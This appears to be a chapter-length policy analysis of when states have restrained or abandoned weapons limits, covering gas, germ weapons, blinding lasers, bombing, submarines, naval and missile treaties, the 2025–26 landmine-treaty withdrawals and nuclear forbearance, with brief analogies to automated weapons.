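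Churchill was willing to use gas first. In the summer of 1944, with flying bombs hitting London, he told his chiefs of staff that he might ask them to drench German cities with gas, and he compared the moral objection to changing fashions in women's skirts. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, emphasises that the chiefs' report of 26 July rejected the idea entirely on military grounds, and concludes that the generals and the prospect of retaliation, rather than protocols and taboos, kept gas out of the war. But Churchill complained in reply that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", which suggests that he saw moral opinion as an obstacle, though not one that would have stopped him by itself.

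Price and Tannenwald accept that threats mattered, but ask why governments dreaded gas in particular when they were willing to firebomb cities and sink merchant ships, which also invited retaliation. They argue that decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart, so that armies neglected to prepare for it and leaders saw its use as a grave political step. If they are right, the norm underlies both of the other explanations. SIPRI's history partly supports this. It finds that armed forces were generally reluctant to acquire gas before the war, but attributes this to officers' doubts about its usefulness as well as the political consequences of buying it.

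The Pacific war is probably the best evidence for the norm. The United States had not ratified the protocol, Japan had only about 7,500 tons of gas, and Japanese troops were fighting from caves and tunnels where gas could have been very effective. American planners did allow for Japan using gas against an invasion of its home islands, so Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying that there was no threat of retaliation. SIPRI also reports serious doubts about the story that Roosevelt vetoed a plan to gas Iwo Jima. Even so, fear of retaliation alone does not seem enough to explain American restraint. That restraint was weakening by the end of the war. After the losses at Iwo Jima, General Marshall kept raising the possibility of using gas, and by the time the atomic bomb was ready, American leaders had become less opposed to using gas first.

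The norm's clearest contribution was a line both sides could recognise. Scharre and Lamberth quote Thomas Schelling's observation that "some gas" raises complicated questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" is simple. Schelling called such a line a focal point, an obvious limit that rivals can settle on without detailed bargaining. Limits on bombing, which were a matter of degree, broke down.

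Even when mustard gas was released by accident in the Second World War, neither side treated it as the start of a gas war. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari set off an explosion on an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs, and at least 83 servicemen died of mustard-gas injuries. The Allies censored the news. When it leaked, they announced that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

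Of the four conditions, a norm and an alliance both helped keep gas out of the fighting in Europe. Verification was fairly easy because soldiers can usually tell when they have been attacked with gas. These conditions would probably not have been enough if either side had expected gas to win the war, or had lacked the means to retaliate.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol decades earlier, but it used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988. Much of what had protected European armies from gas was missing. Scharre and Lamberth say that both sides used chemical weapons, but Iran's ability to retaliate was far smaller. Gas was also useful to Iraq against massed infantry attacks by troops who often had poor protection. Outside powers mostly wanted Iran not to win and did little to punish Iraq.

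Price and Tannenwald still find traces of a norm. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then it pleaded self-defence rather than claiming, as Germany had in 1915, that gas was no crueller than shellfire. But the norm had always protected some people more than others. The 1899 declaration bound its members only in wars among themselves, and Italy excused its gas attacks on Ethiopia in 1935–36 by saying that Ethiopians were not civilized. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same language against his critics in 1988, when he told them that they lived on a civilized and peaceful continent. A norm that weakens when the victims are poor and distant is hard to distinguish from fear of retaliation, because those victims usually cannot retaliate.

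In August 2013 the Syrian government killed many hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in Ghouta, outside Damascus. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argues that the attack was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons. Both sides in the war denied using gas, there was a wide public outcry, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) adds that gas provoked the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

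E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that after Syria used chemical weapons, the United States, France and Britain did not carry out the strikes they had threatened, the UN Security Council could not agree on a way to assign blame, and prosecutions looked unlikely. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention.

Price counts obedience, denial and outrage all as evidence for the norm, which leaves little that could count against it. Violators lose little by denying an attack, so a better test is what they have to give up. By that measure the norm had become stronger since the 1980s, because Syria surrendered its declared stocks under threat of attack, while Iraq had faced nothing similar during its war with Iran. But the norm was not strong enough to stop the Syrian government, which was fighting for survival and whose victims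 were mostly civilians without masks.

### Germ weapons and a rival that cheated

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological warfare, ordered American stocks destroyed and limited further research to defence. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation but promised not to be the first to use lethal ones.

Protest had brought chemical and biological weapons to President Nixon's attention. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological warfare. Members of Congress were asking what American policy was, and critics objected to the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes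 a memorandum in which the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also asked for an immediate review, the first in more than 15 years.

The review had little evidence from combat. An October draft, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), states that no one was known to have used biological weapons in modern times. This was wrong, since Japan had spread plague in China in the early 1940s, but the belief meant that supporters of the weapons had no successes to cite. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon called their consequences massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable.

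The United States had nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs to threaten mass destruction. Meselson argued that developing germ weapons would only teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon that could threaten the United States.

The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. That is surely right, but these causes had different effects. Domestic politics forced the review, while military value seems to have determined which weapon Nixon gave up, since he kept the chemical arsenal even though protesters had objected to chemicals at least as strongly as to germs.

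It helped that officials considered chemical and biological weapons separately, although people usually discussed them together. Nixon's secret order carrying out the decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), even required the government to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". Individual scientists had a limited influence. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson with persuading Nixon, some months later, to end military research on toxins as well.

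In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing germ weapons but has no inspections. Scharre and Lamberth note that when the Soviet Union signed, it was building its second-generation biological weapons programme, which was huge, highly secret and continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

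By 1980, American officials suspected the real cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths, and relations with Moscow were very bad. The United States still did not go back to making germ weapons, mainly because Soviet cheating did not make them more useful. Nixon had not made his decision conditional on Soviet behaviour, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It also continued defensive work on vaccines and detection. As in the game where accidents do great harm, holding back was the better choice whatever the rival did.

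The Nixon Foundation describes how the germ laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a centre for cancer research. This probably helped as well, because it left fewer people whose jobs and budgets depended on the old programme.

The United States showed restraint without inspections, but their absence made it easy for the Soviet Union to continue its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might not have changed the minds of Soviet leaders, but they would have made it harder to justify the programme to the people working on it.

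### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a powerful enough laser can also permanently blind a person. In the 1980s, Sweden and the ICRC began campaigning for a ban on blinding people with lasers, before any army had used such a weapon on a large scale. The United States resisted for years, partly because a badly written rule might have restricted the lasers it already relied on.

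By 1995 blinding lasers were close to routine military use. The US Army was preparing to field a rifle-mounted laser system that would find and disable enemy optical sights and could also blind anyone looking through them. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser at arms fairs and listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its uses.

The United States then changed its position. In September 1995 its defence secretary, William Perry, announced a policy against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted system. That month a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol banning such weapons. Domestic campaigning had made the weapon embarrassing, and doctors consulted by the ICRC had made it easy to imagine lasers blinding large numbers of people, with injuries that surgeons could not repair. American forces also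 had a strong interest in a ban, because they depended on eyesight and optical equipment more than most of their likely enemies did, and cheap blinding lasers would have spread quickly.

The protocol forbids states only to use, or transfer to anyone, lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, including an eye behind ordinary glasses. It does not forbid making or storing them. States may still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily, and lasers that attack cameras and sights. They may also use range-finders and target designators, even if these sometimes blind somebody, as long as they take feasible precautions. The ICRC had wanted a wider rule against deliberately blinding people with any laser. The narrower rule let the United States give up blinding lasers while keeping everything it considered essential. American troops later used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq.

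Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban on blinding lasers remarkably successful. They count the rule against permanent blinding, like "no gas", among the clear lines that states can keep to. A doctor can see that a victim has been blinded, but an inspector would find it harder to tell whether a laser is banned, because the protocol depends on what the designers intended and similar equipment can do several jobs.

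States gave up blinding lasers mainly because of a norm and domestic politics. There were no inspections, and alliances played little part. But the ban has been easy to keep, because an army that can see an enemy soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. It also helped that when the ban was adopted in 1995, few officers had built careers or tactics around these weapons.

### Telling a norm from self-interest

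Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the argument about norms because nobody doubts that they work. Tannenwald's account starts with the decade after 1945, when the United States had a near-monopoly and little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea or in the crises over Berlin, Indochina and the islands near Taiwan, and in 1991 it effectively ruled out using one against Iraq. Its armed forces were fully prepared to use nuclear weapons, so unreadiness, which explains some of the restraint with gas, does not explain the restraint here.

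The taboo against using nuclear weapons developed gradually. Many Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a stigma emerged only after the much larger hydrogen bomb made it hard to call nuclear weapons proportionate. The stigma later extended to small nuclear weapons, regardless of their military usefulness. But Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, the opinions of allies and luck also help explain why the weapons weren't used. Lamberth and Scharre call the nuclear taboo a rare case in which norms mattered even when the target could not retaliate in kind, and add that it may be weakening. The taboo applies only to use, and the states that observe it have kept their arsenals.

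Records of individual decisions are useful for ruling out explanations. Britain had gas stocks in 1944, so a shortage cannot explain why it held back, and the Geneva Protocol did not legally bind the United States in the Pacific. The records are much less useful for judging how much each remaining cause mattered. To measure the influence of the clergy's objections, we would need to know what Churchill would have done in July 1944 if his chiefs of staff had told him that gas would work.

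Reading the documents more closely does not entirely solve this problem. Price and Tannenwald argue that norms shape what states take their interests to be. An army that finds gas disreputable trains little with it, and its officers may then sincerely report that gas has little military use. A document that gives only military reasons could therefore still reflect a norm. Moral reasons can also hide military ones, since a president who gives up a weapon because it is useless has good reason to present the decision as a moral act.

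The most informative cases are those in which the norm clearly conflicts with self-interest. The weapon must offer a large advantage, the enemy must be unable to respond in kind, and the state must be in real danger of losing. Price and Tannenwald accept that the United States may never have faced such a test with nuclear weapons, because its vital interests were not at stake when it considered using them. Iraq, which used gas in the 1980s, came closest of the cases here to meeting all these conditions.

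## Limits that broke down: bombing, submarines, missiles and landmines

The limits on gas and blinding lasers survived partly because states had little to gain by breaking them. States have also limited weapons they valued more, and many of those limits failed, some within months and others after thirty years. These failures are the best evidence of which pressures lead states to abandon restraint.

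### Bombing cities

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years, mostly because nobody knew what attacks from the air would be like. In 1907 they renewed the ban and also forbade bombarding undefended towns. Scharre and Lamberth write that a German airship bombed Liège, in Belgium, a month into the First World War, and all sides were soon bombing each other's cities.

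A better rule was hard to write because factories, ports and railway stations are mostly in cities. A 1923 draft barred aircrews from attacking a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could still attack if the enemy forces were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted the draft, and an enemy on the ground probably could not have told whether a crew had followed it.

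When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that Poland's inability to hit back mattered more. Hitler was much more careful with Britain and reserved any decision on terror bombing for himself.

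The restraint between Britain and Germany lasted about nine months. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, dates the first strategic raid to the night of 11 May 1940, when British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Three days later German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths, and on 15 May Britain officially began its bombing offensive against Germany. British crews aimed at oil plants and railways but were so inaccurate that in practice they bombed the surrounding towns. Hitler reportedly thought someone on the British side had lost his head, and did not retaliate in kind.

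On 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and bombed the capital, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin, Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the breakdown on accident, miscalculation and anger, since each side believed it was only retaliating. In the repeated game, too, a state that permanently abandons restraint after one defection punishes mistakes as harshly as cheating. Under that strategy, if each month brings a 5% chance of a mistake that looks deliberate, the limit has a 46% chance of breaking down within a year.

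Accident is only part of the explanation. Legro notes that Churchill had already asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. France had fallen, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany, and Churchill said he saw no way through without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". A government in that position has little reason to accept that a raid on its capital was a mistake.

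Bombing also had no limit as simple as "no gas", since it was lawful in some places and not others. Leaders could lock gas away in depots, but the bombers were already flying over enemy territory at night, and keeping to the limit depended on how well junior officers navigated.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules for submarines had a worse defect, because obeying them could get a submarine's crew killed. Under traditional naval law, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant ship and could sometimes sink it, but had to get the people on board to safety before sinking it. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew and is easy to ram or shell once it surfaces.

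German submarines mostly followed the rules when the First World War began. But Britain had started arming its merchant ships in 1913. The government told Parliament that the guns were only for defence against other armed merchant ships, but it instructed captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests then restrained Germany on and off until January 1917, when it returned to unrestricted attacks, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

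At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. The naval powers restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936, although submarines were no better able to follow them than before. In September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to follow them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and radio now let even an unarmed ship report a submarine's position to nearby warships. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped. The US government had protested strongly in 1915, but in December 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

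As with jamming a drone that needs a person's permission to attack, the enemy could make obeying the rule more costly whenever it liked.

Rules that allow some attacks also give violators an excuse. In September 1939 a German naval staff officer suggested letting submarines sink darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed, provided captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. At the Nuremberg trials, German naval officers said the navy never issued such an order. A complete ban on submarines would have ruled out the excuse of mistaken identity.

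### Why some accidents ended restraint

Accidents happened with gas too, but neither Britain nor Germany responded by starting a gas war. Legro attributes this restraint to military culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that has built its plans around a forbidden method will tend to treat an enemy's accident as deliberate, while one that dislikes the method will look for an innocent explanation or keep the incident quiet.

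The submarine cases concern how accidents arise. On 3 September 1939 the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain had explicit orders to follow the rules, and visibility that evening was good. He said the ship had been zigzagging without lights, but neither claim was true. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had trained his crews to be aggressive and to attack trade, and he alone among the German leaders suspected that one of his captains was responsible. That December the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft then chased the submarine away. The Royal Navy had a culture centred on battleships and trained submarine crews mainly to gather intelligence and occasionally attack warships.

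The bombing cases concern how states responded to accidents. Britain's air force had believed since the First World War that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, and its chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that the effect on morale was twenty times the material effect. The German air force mainly prepared to support armies. Legro thinks this difference explains why Germany ignored the British raids in May 1940, while Britain responded to a single German mistake in August by bombing Berlin.

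Both armies were reluctant to use gas. German officers thought it would slow their offensives, and British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in 1939 and killed several German soldiers, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.

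Legro compares culture with three other explanations across seven cases. These are friction (Clausewitz's term for the confusion and chance of battle), the fear of losing an advantage by waiting, and the common view that armed forces always favour escalation. By his count, culture predicts all seven outcomes, the common view predicts three, and friction and fear predict two each.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because Legro already knew what had happened when he decided what each theory predicted. Self-interest also explains some of the difference. British surface ships had already cleared most German merchant shipping from the seas, so British submarines had less to gain from breaking the rules. Legro replies that for most of the interwar period the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping, and still did not seriously plan a submarine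 blockade. This is a good reply, but by Legro's own account the US Navy had also neglected submarines between the wars, and it dropped all restrictions on the first day of its war with Japan.

Culture therefore seems to influence how a service handles an accident more than whether it will escalate when its government wants to. The origin of these beliefs is also unclear, and one reviewer of Legro's book on the same cases called explaining it a remaining challenge. The argument still matters for automation, because if a service trains its crews to rely on automatic fire, as the US Army did with Patriot, a rule against it is likely to be fragile.

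### The battleship ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted how many large warships states could own rather than how they used them. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France agreed to keep their tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, hoping to avoid an expensive arms race. The ratio did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Talks to include them failed in 1927 but succeeded in 1930.

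The naval limits broke down because Japan turned against them. The ratio fixed the balance of power as it stood in 1922, and Japan resented its smaller share. In 1930 an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted that year's treaty, and naval officers who opposed the treaties later prevailed. When the powers met in 1935 to renew the agreements, Japan walked out and let them expire. Verification was not the weak point, because battleships are hard to hide and inspectors could not have stopped Japan from leaving openly.

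In 1936 the remaining powers, Britain, France and the United States, signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause" that would raise their limits if Japan stayed out. The clause let them keep some restraint without falling far behind, but the treaty became irrelevant when war began in 1939.

### Missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it because a side that could shoot down its rival's missiles might feel safe to attack, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the withdrawal mainly to worries about missiles from North Korea and Iran, neither of which was a party to the treaty, rather than to Russia's behaviour.

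Two other changes helped to end the treaty. Defences that were hopeless against thousands of Soviet missiles looked more practical against a handful of North Korean ones, so the United States was giving up more by keeping the limit. It also had a new president. Bill Clinton had put off a decision on national missile defence in 2000, but George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and announced the withdrawal that December.

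The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 2007 Russia was complaining that the treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists also worried about Chinese missiles. Russia also cheated, and its tests of banned missiles came to light in 2012. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

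The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, but American intelligence found the violation without them. The United States lacked a response that would make Russia stop. It withdrew from the treaty about five years after accusing Russia, which also freed Russia from the limit it was already breaking.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that China's nuclear build-up could make further reductions harder.

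An expiry date makes a limit easier to accept, but harder to keep when relations are bad. The missile-defence treaty stayed in force until a government decided to leave, while New START could end simply because the two governments failed to agree on a successor.

### Landmines

States first tried to regulate landmines rather than ban them. Rules agreed in 1980 allowed mines near towns if the mines were close to a military target or if signs and fences warned civilians. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person. Only 14 states supported a ban at a conference in 1995, but 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

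Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, notes that Finland joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 even though Finns overwhelmingly believed their defence depended on mines and Russia, their neighbour, had refused to join. Majamaa attributes the decision to a broader idea of security that included a strong international community. Finland finished destroying its mines in August 2015, more than a year after Russia had seized Crimea.

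The five withdrawals began in March 2025, when the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that they cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. According to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025), they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland followed, citing its defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine. Its parliament approved the withdrawal by a wide margin, 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*.

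| State | Joined | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

The demining charity MAG gave the first four dates, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that Poland was the last to leave.

Russia had always been outside the treaty, so its absence alone cannot explain the timing. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's study of Finland, *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (2026), puts most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in the United States and Finland, and demographic and economic conditions. The harm from mines had not become less visible. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929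 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

The treaty's terms may have encouraged early exits. Abramson (2026) explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that a state at war cannot withdraw. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension. A government that fears invasion and might want mines therefore has a reason to leave while still at peace.

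The norm against landmines still has some influence. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty, and more than 150 other states remain members. The states that withdrew followed the legal procedure and gave six months' notice, and Finland still says it supports the treaty's humanitarian aims. But a clear rule and a strong stigma did not keep these five states in the treaty once they thought mines would help against a likely invader that had never accepted the ban.

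American restraint on mines depended mostly on who was in office. The United States never joined the treaty, but Abramson notes that in the years before 2025 it had stopped producing mines and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden administration's restrictions by memo, while Finland needed a parliamentary vote and a six-month wait to make a similar change.

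### How much a temporary limit is worth

A limit that eventually failed can still be evidence of restraint for the years in which it held. Finland's compliance with the landmine ban after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 is stronger evidence than its earlier membership, because the temptation to keep mines had grown. The missile-defence treaty also remained in force through the tense early 1980s, when the United States was investing heavily in missile-defence research. The nine months of restraint in bombing are weaker evidence, because for much of that time neither side urgently needed to attack the other's cities.

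Temporary limits can also have lasting effects. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 53 million mines, and a state that leaves has to replace what it gave up. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland is moving to restart domestic production. Rebuilding takes time and is hard to hide, so neighbours get a warning that they would not get if an army switched its missile batteries to automatic mode.

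## Why states gave up nuclear weapons programmes: alliances and domestic politics

Five states left the landmine ban once an invasion seemed possible. Nuclear weapons would protect a threatened state far better than mines, yet only ten of the many states with the scientists and industry to build them have ever done so. Nuclear forbearance is a state's decision not to seek nuclear weapons it could have built, or to stop seeking them. It is common enough for researchers to study statistically, which they cannot do with restraint over gas or blinding lasers.

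### Protection as a substitute for the bomb

A security guarantee is a promise by a powerful state, the patron, to defend another. Early statistical studies reached different conclusions about whether guarantees from nuclear-armed patrons keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) describes two studies in which states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons but no less likely to pursue them. Other studies found that such states were more likely to start a programme.

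Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce states' interest in nuclear weapons. The effect appeared at every stage, from exploring the option to pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. According to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Bleek and Lorber improved the data on guarantees and worked out why earlier studies had conflicted.

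Studies of this kind usually treat each country in each year as a separate observation. That produces thousands of observations, but only ten countries that built a bomb, so classifying a few countries differently can change the result. For example, Narang says that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not pursue nuclear weapons, largely because of their American alliances. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) treats the same three as exceptions, because each went some way towards a weapon despite its security guarantee.

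Some guarantees are also more believable than others. Britain and France built nuclear weapons as NATO members because they doubted that the United States would risk New York to save London or Paris. Using data on defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, Narang finds that allies were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the treaty defined precisely when it applied and the two armed forces had closer institutional ties. He argues that such treaties are more believable because they are harder to negotiate and carry out. The pattern may also arise because patrons offer these treaties mainly to allies they already trust.

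Patrons often protect states that are in danger, which are also the states most tempted to build a bomb. This would make security guarantees look less effective than they are. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that nuclear programmes can also shape the commitments great powers make. An ally may therefore have a strong guarantee because it once threatened to build a bomb.

### What treaty membership shows

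Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

Because governments choose whether to join the NPT, that record is not conclusive evidence of the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes some governments that never wanted a bomb and signed gladly, and others that wanted one and signed reluctantly under pressure. In some countries, one government signed and its successor regretted it. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart, because every member has a reason to look as if it never wanted a bomb.

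This selection problem can make a useless treaty look very effective. Suppose 80 countries have no interest in the bomb and 20 are tempted by it. Each tempted country has a 10% chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not it has joined the treaty.

| | Uninterested countries | Tempted countries | Average yearly chance of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 75 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Non-members | 5 | 15 | 7.5% |

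Members in this invented example are twelve times less likely to start a programme, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances that year, and then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those rates held for ten years, about 11% of members and half of non-members would start a programme.

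Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb will try to hide that. CSIS says such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. It calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but says the question may never be firmly settled. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty probably restrains some members, though by less than the nearly sixfold difference suggests.

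### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that selection makes this record misleading. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, he argues, states that depended on American trade or protection avoided starting programmes because they had so much to lose. Only isolated, inward-looking governments went ahead, and sanctions had little effect on them. The record of imposed sanctions therefore leaves out the states that the threat deterred.

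Miller tests this with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In a roundtable on his later book in ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald finds his emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing. But a government that depends on the United States often also has an American guarantee and an open economy, so statistics cannot easily show which of the three kept it from building a bomb.

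Even nuclear technology can make a state dependent on others. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme attracts monitoring and makes the state more vulnerable to sanctions.

### Pressure from the protector

West Germany's history shows why a security guarantee may not be enough. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German territory. The promise did not rule out getting them elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed producing them jointly with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after he returned to power in France. West Germany then hoped for a share in a NATO nuclear force.

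In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies West German policy from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a patron may also need to threaten to abandon its ally. West Germany was vulnerable to such a threat because it could not defend itself against the Soviet Union without American forces. But the threat had to be conditional, because an ally that expects its patron to leave anyway has more reason to build a bomb.

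Domestic politics affected when West Germany signed the NPT. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's coalition was divided over the treaty and did not sign it. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, signed it in November 1969, about five weeks after taking office.

President Nixon withdrew troops from South Korea and told allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a nuclear weapons programme, then agreed under heavy American pressure to end it in exchange for security assurances (Lind and Press 2025). South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and in early 1976 it dropped plans to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel.

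Baillie (2018) argues that allies judge a security guarantee by the patron's capability, interests and resolve, and that the guarantee substitutes for their own nuclear weapons only while they find it credible. Deployed troops seem especially persuasive. The EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* notes that more than two years into Donald Trump's first presidency, American allies showed little sign of seeking nuclear weapons, and suggests this was because US military deployments remained strong.

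Taiwan's programme began after China tested its first bomb in 1964. American pressure in the 1970s restricted the work but didn't end it. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of the programme, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. The United States could no longer threaten to withdraw a formal defence guarantee, because its defence treaty with Taiwan had ended in 1980, but Taiwan still depended on American weapons and nuclear fuel.

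Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* uses Taiwan to show that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. This is an important exception to his general finding that sanctions come too late. The case also shows that a patron may need inside information to detect a programme, since inspectors and American officials were both watching Taiwan and it still took an insider to expose the work.

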